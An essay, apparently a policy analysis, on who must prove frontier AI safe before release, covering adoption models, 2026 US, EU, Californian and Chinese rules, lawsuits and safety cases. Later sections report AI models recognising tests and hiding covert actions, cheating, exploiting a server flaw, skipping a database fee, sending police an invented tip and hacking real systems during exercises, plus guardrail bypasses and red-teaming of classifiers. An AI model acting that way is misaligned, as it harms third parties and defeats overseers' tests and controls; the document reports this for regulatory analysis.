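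Taleb and colleagues answer part of this objection. They would not apply their principle to a monster in Loch Ness, because it could harm only people near the lake. They also treat a risk as practically zero if the same kind of event has happened many times in nature without causing ruin. Physicists used similar reasoning when critics feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, pointing out that cosmic rays had long been causing collisions at least as energetic. A developer can therefore sometimes meet the burden of proof without new tests. A minimum-evidence rule like Sweden's would also exclude risks that somebody made up.

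### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The value of waiting depends on where the evidence comes from. Two economic models of AI adoption are based on opposite assumptions about the source of evidence and lead to different conclusions.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that eventually causes a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched can't switch back, and they keep suffering damage in proportion to the technology's capability. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the flaw exists, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

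In their numerical example, the chance of a flaw starts at 20%, a flaw takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, and half of the sectors that have switched get stuck. A disaster causes damage in each affected sector equal to one to five times that sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table gives the model's best path if no disaster happens.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance of a flaw | Sectors that should have switched, if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows 3.8% a year |
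|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption starts slowly and then accelerates. A faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly, because its possible damage grows along with its capability. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them. If the damage would be smaller than the sector's output, however, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

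In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They show that a regulator can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while letting other sectors choose freely. This resembles requiring prior approval for the riskiest uses, except that the passage of time serves as the proof of safety.

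How much society learns from years without a disaster depends heavily on how soon a flaw in the technology would cause one. If a flaw took 1,000 years on average to cause a disaster, 40 years without one would lower the chance that the flaw exists only from 20% to 19.4%. For very rare disasters, somebody has to look for the flaw directly.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects to the assumption that society learns about a technology's harms without using it. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by adopting the technology and detect them more easily as adoption widens. Laboratory tests suit medicines and many physical products, but they may miss harms that depend on how people change their behaviour, such as the effects of a social media algorithm or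 of students using AI at school.

His model has two periods, which count equally. Suppose that in each period the technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, also does damage of 3. The table shows how widely society should adopt the technology in the first period.

| Chance that it is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, adoption reversible | Learning by doing, adoption irreversible |
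|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 45%, adopting a reversible technology for one period has an expected loss of 0.35. But full adoption reveals whether the technology is harmful, and the 55% chance of a good second period more than makes up for that loss. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist should slow down and a moderate pessimist should try the technology on a limited scale, and neither would learn anything from a complete ban.

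Gans writes mainly about harms such as misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks, which society can survive and learn from. His argument applies to catastrophes only if smaller harms give a warning first. A minor leak at a virus laboratory might expose bad procedures in time to fix them, but a leak that starts a pandemic would expose them too late. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption could help people learn, but add that it could also increase the risk. A regulator therefore needs to know whether limited use would reveal the danger without triggering it.

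### Where the decision flips

Suppose a technology would bring $100 billion of ordinary benefits and has some chance of causing a disaster. If we ignore everything else, the technology is worth allowing if the expected loss is below $100 billion. The largest disaster in the table would cost $10,000 trillion, or many decades of world output.

| Chance of disaster | Disaster costs $1 trillion | Disaster costs $100 trillion | Disaster costs $10,000 trillion |
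|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| 1 in 10,000 | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

The decision changes at a chance of 1 in 10 for the smallest disaster, 1 in 1,000 for the middle one and 1 in 100,000 for the largest. Few tests can show whether a risk is slightly above or below 1 in 100,000, so with the largest disaster the burden of proof will often decide the outcome.

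At a chance of 1 in 10,000, the largest disaster has an expected loss of $1,000 billion. But the technology might also prevent another disaster of the same size. If it lowers the chance of that other disaster by more than 9 in 100,000, allowing it is better than refusing it. As the disasters get larger, the $100 billion of ordinary benefits matters less, until the only important question is whether the technology adds more catastrophic risk than it removes.

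The regulator can also require testing first. Suppose testing delays the technology enough to lose 20% of all its benefits, including any protection it provides. The test catches 95% of technologies that would cause the disaster and never stops a safe one. The table gives the expected net benefit of each choice in billions of dollars.

| Expected loss that the technology prevents | Allow at once | Test first | Refuse |
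|---|---|---|---|
| None | −900 | 30 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 830 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 4,100 | 4,030 | 0 |

In the second row, the technology prevents as much expected loss as it causes. Immediate approval is then better than refusal, but testing first is better than both. Immediate approval is the best choice only if the technology prevents nearly five times as much expected loss as it causes. An emergency vaccine might meet that condition during a deadly pandemic, when each month of delay means many deaths.

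Post-market control could replace the test if it stopped enough disasters in time. In the first row, it would have to stop more than 93% of them to do better than testing first. Three features make that unlikely:

- **Irreversibility** means that withdrawing the technology doesn't end the harm.
- **Spread** makes the disaster larger and gives the regulator more places in which to stop it.
- **Speed** shortens the time between the first warning and the worst damage.

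A medicine that harms patients one at a time usually has none of the three features, while an escaped virus can have all of them. But requiring proof of safety first also depends on a test that can find the danger. If the test in the first row caught only half of the dangerous technologies, testing first would have an expected net cost of $420 billion, and the regulator should refuse the technology until someone developed a better test.

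## Who has to show what today before an advanced AI model is released?

A test before release helps only if someone has to run it and someone can act on the result, and few rules for advanced AI ensure both. Neither US nor EU law requires developers to prove that a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models of its time) is safe before they release it. China requires companies to pass an assessment before they offer a model to the public, but the assessment mainly covers the content of the model's output.

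| Rule | Who must produce evidence? | Who must persuade? | How strongly? | What is allowed meanwhile? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nobody, though companies may share models | Nobody | No standard | Release | The company |
| US export order on two Anthropic models, June 2026, since lifted | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | No access for foreign nationals | Commerce Department |
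| California law | Developer | The state, if it alleges a breach | More probable than not | Release | The company, with courts deciding on penalties |
| EU AI Act | Developer | The European Commission, if it wants a restriction | The restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | Release | The company first, the Commission later |
| Chinese rules for public services | Provider | Provider | Set pass rates on test questions | No public service | Cyberspace Administration |
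| Companies' own rules | Company staff | Staff who want to release with ordinary safeguards | In some cases, enough to rule out the danger | Release with stronger safeguards | The company's leaders |

### The US executive order and its unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It invites developers to give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government reviews only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and defend against them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models are capable enough for the order to cover. The order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory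 licensing.

Drug developers also face a 30-day wait before their first human trial, but the FDA can stop the trial during that time. Under this order, officials cannot block a release even if they find a danger, and a company can refuse to share a model without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review may be too short to find some risks. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their models, and the White House was pressing Meta to do the same.

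The details were left to a framework that the administration completed on 3 August, as confirmed by an official who did not describe its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had not published the framework by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what was still unknown, including which models the framework covers.

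Three people familiar with the policy said it exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). These models have been less capable than the best closed ones, which is a reason to worry less about them. But a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied, so a check before release will matter more for open models than for closed ones once open models become capable enough to be dangerous.

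The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. It recommends adding outside assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, and publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass, but it doesn't apply to the criteria for partners or the level of risk that officials would tolerate. Henry and Ottaviani's model suggests that developers and evaluators both do better when the standard is fixed in advance, but companies also need to see the standard to aim for it.

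### How an export order took two models off the market

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) cites press reports that the decision was prompted by another US company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' guardrails. This might have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

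Like most licence requirements, the letter put the burden of persuasion on the company, but it was unclear what Anthropic had to show. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not at first publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and that other models shared them. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the prediction was plausible if the standard was that nobody could get around the guardrails.

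The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Users got the models back on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic said it would let federal authorities test future models before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score how serious a bypass is (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). These promises concerned future conduct and were not evidence that the two models were safe.

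OpenAI planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, but at the government's request it released them only to a small group of partners. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default".

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the review is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. That conclusion fits what happened that month, when officials decided who could use two companies' models and when. But the executive order doesn't give AI developers the protections that drug developers have, which are a right to approval if they meet the statute's terms and a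 right to a hearing if the FDA disagrees.

The government's legal position is also weak. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Just Security argued separately that a compulsory approval system would need authority from an existing statute or a new one. An order can still be effective even if a court later strikes it down, because the company loses sales from the first day and the case may take months.

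### California and New York: publish a plan and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

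The law therefore puts a burden of production on the developer but no burden of persuasion. A company could publish an assessment that found a serious risk and release the model the same day, as long as its own framework allowed this. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation but would have to prove the violation in court. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about a millionth of the company's value. The law is more likely to work through publicity and what officials learn from the reports than through fines. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law reaches some models before release.

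New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is similar, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. Even with the ban, the state would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable, much as the EPA has to for chemicals.

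### The EU: a file at release and questions afterwards

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission rejects the argument if it isn't "sufficiently substantiated", so the developer loses if the evidence is unclear.

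That burden concerns only whether the stricter duties apply. A developer subject to them must test its model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable with a margin of safety, and they must send the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why. In many cases they also need outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google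 signed, while Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to show that it complies by other adequate means.

The code formally requires the developer to show that its model is safe, but the developer is the first to judge whether it has done so, and it can release the model before officials have examined the report. The EU's registration of chemicals works in much the same way.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. The Commission has to justify using these powers, but it can force the developer to supply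 the evidence, which the EPA could seldom do under the 1976 chemicals law.

The AI Office has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The page also links to reports of similar demands from the US Federal Trade Commission in October.

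### China: approval for what a model says

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to premarket approval. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must first carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice a service can't launch until officials accept it. They had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

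A national standard describes the assessment and lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, terrorism, pornography, discrimination, and violations of trade secrets and privacy. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000 of these questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

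A company can meet this burden because the standard is numerical and tolerates errors. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. This rule may work for offensive or politically forbidden text, where a single bad answer usually does limited harm, but it provides little assurance against a rare catastrophe. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions would, by the rule of three, be compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. Separate Chinese guidance covers weapons and loss of control, but it is advisory. The measures also exempt models that companies develop or use without offering them to the public, so a company could have a dangerous model for a long time before it had to file.

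The Chinese rules also illustrate the risk that officials could use this power for purposes other than safety. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, argues that China's government has a veto over which AI products people can use and what those products can output. It warns that US officials who vet models could likewise extract concessions unrelated to safety. A public standard limited to particular dangers, with a right of appeal, would reduce that risk but not remove it.

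### Rules that companies set themselves

Most leading developers have also written their own safety rules. These typically name dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and require stronger safeguards once a model has them. Tests for these capabilities are often inconclusive, so it matters what a company does when it can't tell whether its model has them.

Some companies have treated a model as dangerous when they couldn't show that it wasn't. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections against misuse for weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. It said that it had ruled out the danger for earlier models but could no longer do so. OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent. Inside these companies, anyone who wanted to use the ordinary safeguards had to show that they were enough. If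 they couldn't, the company still released the product, with stronger safeguards, whereas under drug law an applicant that leaves the same doubt can't sell its product.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. The company could act on such a forecast because it knows its own plans and nobody can sue it for being too careful with its own product, whereas a regulator that had to prove harm could hardly have done so. However, the filing was part of a planned share offering, and the prospect of rapid progress may attract investors as well as alarm them.

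Companies can also rewrite these rules. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a much more conditional one, arguing that stopping alone would help little if less careful rivals carried on. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The argument about rivals has some force, but accepting it makes the rules weaker as competition grows.

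California's law has made such promises partly enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face the same penalty of up to $1 million. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. These rules encourage companies to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to less in them.

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee at each company review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, though its text suggests that some of these steps may later become law.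 Acting together can also expose companies to lawsuits, and Bot Mutiny mentions one that accuses four developers of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### Asking a court to stop development

Anyone who thinks these rules are too weak can sue, but has to make the case. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to ChatGPT users, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October. They want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). If the states persuade the courts to grant that order, the burden will move to OpenAI, which will have to show that such a model shares those values before building it.

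After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. No court had ordered the pause, and OpenAI itself decides when the safeguards are sufficient.

The broadest case began on 12 November, when Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported. They rely on California's law against unfair competition and on public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the community at large. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

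- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves;
- building AI that matches or surpasses people across the board;
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that could slip out of their developers' control.

US law has often let companies judge the safety of their own products, as when a food maker declares a new ingredient safe. The complaint's claim that no other industry is allowed to "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products" may still be true of products that could kill everyone.

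The plaintiffs' evidence includes past incidents and the defendants' own warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. That figure would count against them if they had to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not. It could help them if they need only show that the companies are imposing an unreasonable risk, because it is 250 times the one-in-a-thousand risk that Justice Stevens thought might well be significant in the benzene case. But the figure is one executive's guess about AI as a whole, and the judge will have to decide whether particular companies' practices are unlawful.

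The groups must also show that they have standing to sue. The unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and a similar requirement ended the 2026 asbestos challenges. In 2023, the California Supreme Court made the law's requirement easier to meet when it accepted that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to.

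If the plaintiffs seek an order before trial, the judge will weigh both their chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A very large possible harm can partly make up for a weaker case, so this is one of the few places in existing law where the risk of an unlikely but very large harm could lighten the plaintiffs' burden. Unless the judge grants the order, the companies may keep developing and releasing models while the case continues.

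## Could an AI developer meet a duty to show safety?

A duty to show safety is useful only if a developer could, in principle, meet it. For advanced AI, the usual proposal is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Nuclear plants already need one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that governments might ask developers for a similar case before they train a frontier model.

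In the United States and Europe, a developer can sell a model without first getting an authority to accept a safety case for it. But Anthropic publishes risk reports that come close to safety cases, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of these reports.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chatbot to the public, and the danger is that it could help someone make a biological weapon.

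| Part | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Public access to the model raises the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by less than 1 in 10,000 |
| Argument | The model can't give significant help, or safeguards stop people from getting it, and the model doesn't undermine the tests or the safeguards |
| Evidence | Tests of the model's knowledge and skill, attempts to break the safeguards, and records of how the model behaves |
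| Conditions | The safeguards cover all users, nobody steals the model, and the developer doesn't change it much |

The developer also has to define "significant help". Anthropic's threshold, as quoted in *CB Threat Models*, is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

A developer may need more than one safety case for the same model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Fable 5 has broader filters and is on general release, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. A safety case for Fable 5 relies mostly on the filters, while one for Mythos 5 has to rely more on who the users are.

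### "The model can't do it"

The simplest argument for safety is that the model lacks the ability to cause harm. Developers test this with exam questions and practical problems, and sometimes by comparing people who use the model with people who have only a search engine. If skilled testers can't get useful help from the model on any of the difficult steps, the argument is strong, and it doesn't depend on filters or users' intentions.

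The tests are much less informative once a model does well. A model that answers exam questions may still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work, so a high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but the developer can no longer show that it isn't. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

The company can no longer make this argument for its newest models. According to *CB Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, has probably crossed the threshold and can save even experts substantial time. Anthropic says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Once models are this capable, more testing can't restore the argument, so the developer has to rely on safeguards.

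### "The safeguards hold"

Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons include classifiers (AI filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen), later review of conversations, access controls, and payments to outsiders who report weaknesses.

Suppose 100 people a year seriously try to misuse the model, and without safeguards it would give each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out an attack they couldn't otherwise manage. That is an average of 0.1 attacks a year. To meet the claim of 1 in 10,000, the safeguards have to stop 99.9% of these people. By the rule of three, testers would need 3,000 failed attempts in a row to show this. If a more capable model raised each person's chance to 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to stop 99.99%, and testers would need 30,000 failed attempts. Safeguards that were good enough for one model can therefore be too weak for its successor,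 even if they work as well as before.

The arithmetic flatters the developer, because it treats attempts as independent. Somebody who finds a way through can use it again and tell others.

The result of a safety test also depends on who does the testing. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its biological weapons classifiers and compared it with outsiders it had paid to attack them between April and September 2026. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days instead of weeks or months. The human results alone would have made the classifiers look stronger than they were. Anthropic can use the system to find and fix weaknesses, but future attackers may have similar tools.

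Even good classifiers provide no protection when they aren't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in coverage that ended in April 2026. About 50,000 people working for outside vendors used models without the blocking classifiers, and ai.rud.is notes that the same setting stopped the company from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no concerning misuse. Still, a safety case that assumed full coverage would have been wrong for almost a year, and testing the classifiers themselves could not have revealed the error.

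Stronger safeguards also lead to more false refusals. Fable 5 passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use Fable 5 for their research.

### "The model behaves reliably"

A developer can also argue that the model itself will refuse to help with a weapon, even when the filters miss a request. This supports the other two arguments, because a model could otherwise look incapable by deliberately doing badly in a biology test, or weaken safeguards that it helps to write or run.

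When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used another AI to check the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It concluded that GPT-5 was probably not holding back, although the review also found many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in the results. The written reasoning is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model is really doing, and the checklist is useful only if the company answers it accurately.

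Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of records from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding its mistakes. Covert actions fell from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to recognise that it was being tested, and it acted covertly less often when it did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

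It is also dangerous to make the opposite mistake and dismiss harmful behaviour because the model had been told that nothing was real. A model could wrongly believe the same thing at work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor security, but also to motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

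As models get better at recognising tests and hiding what they do, good test results become weaker evidence. Part of the reassurance already comes from use after release. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A rule requiring proof before release would have excluded that evidence.

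### Abilities and faults that tests miss

Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it. Sometimes users get better results by wording a prompt differently. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised an OpenAI model's score on one test from 18% to 79%. The model hadn't changed, so a safety case based on the lower score would have been wrong from the start.

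In 2026, the late discoveries were more often about faults. One was the way around the guardrails on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that prompted the US export order in June. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 test records but left out a relevant set. In August it found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A developer has to find cases of misbehavior before it can state how often they occur, and this was difficult even in Anthropic's own tests.

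### When the tests themselves do harm

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described how Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. It reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip. Its instructions prohibited actions such as creating accounts and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip was dated 18 July and that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. By then, Haiku 4.5 had been on sale for almost a year. The police had treated the tip as spam, but called the delay "unacceptable".

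Other cases came closer to hacking. When Mythos Preview couldn't reach a scientific tool it needed, it used a software flaw to run commands on a university's server. Mythos 5 searched a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and said in most cases Claude had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

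Another test in July had more serious effects. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Drug trials can also hurt people, but the participants, unlike the Philadelphia police, have normally agreed to take part, and the FDA can stop a trial. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before release isn't an adequate way to manage AI risk, because models can be dangerous before the public uses them. A full safety case would therefore have to cover the tests, the company's own use of the model, and its release.

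An AI developer needs test results to show that a model is safe, but it also needs evidence that the model is safe enough to test. Drug developers start by testing on animals and then on a few volunteers. AI developers could start by testing models on computers with no outside connection and add access gradually, although isolated tests reveal less about how a model behaves on the real internet.

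### What METR saw at Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check a safety case only if they see the evidence. METR's most detailed attempt at such a check concerned the danger that AI might speed up AI research so much that safety work and oversight fall behind. SiliconANGLE quotes Anthropic's warning threshold for this as "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the rate before AI sped up the work.

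From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR took no payment. METR compared the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace, as a multiple of the earlier one |
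|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's combined index of test scores | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%, but was much less sure of this. With a threshold of 2, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion, because Anthropic couldn't have shown that it was below the threshold and a regulator couldn't have shown that it was above.

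METR's staff also read the evidence differently. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous about the main estimate. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on expected progress.

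The company had sounded more confident in August, when it wrote in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the best estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and concluded that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to the company's own limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

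Readers can't check most of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove details that could help competitors go faster. That concern is reasonable, and here it is also about safety, since faster competitors would add to the risk. METR could disclose that the redactions were important and describe some of what was missing, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than they ideally should.

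Secrecy doesn't prevent a developer from meeting a burden of proof, because a regulator can read confidential files, as the FDA does. METR was in a weaker position than the FDA because Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data, and METR couldn't hold back a model if the answers were incomplete. METR also worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself.

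### Why drugs and reactors are easier cases

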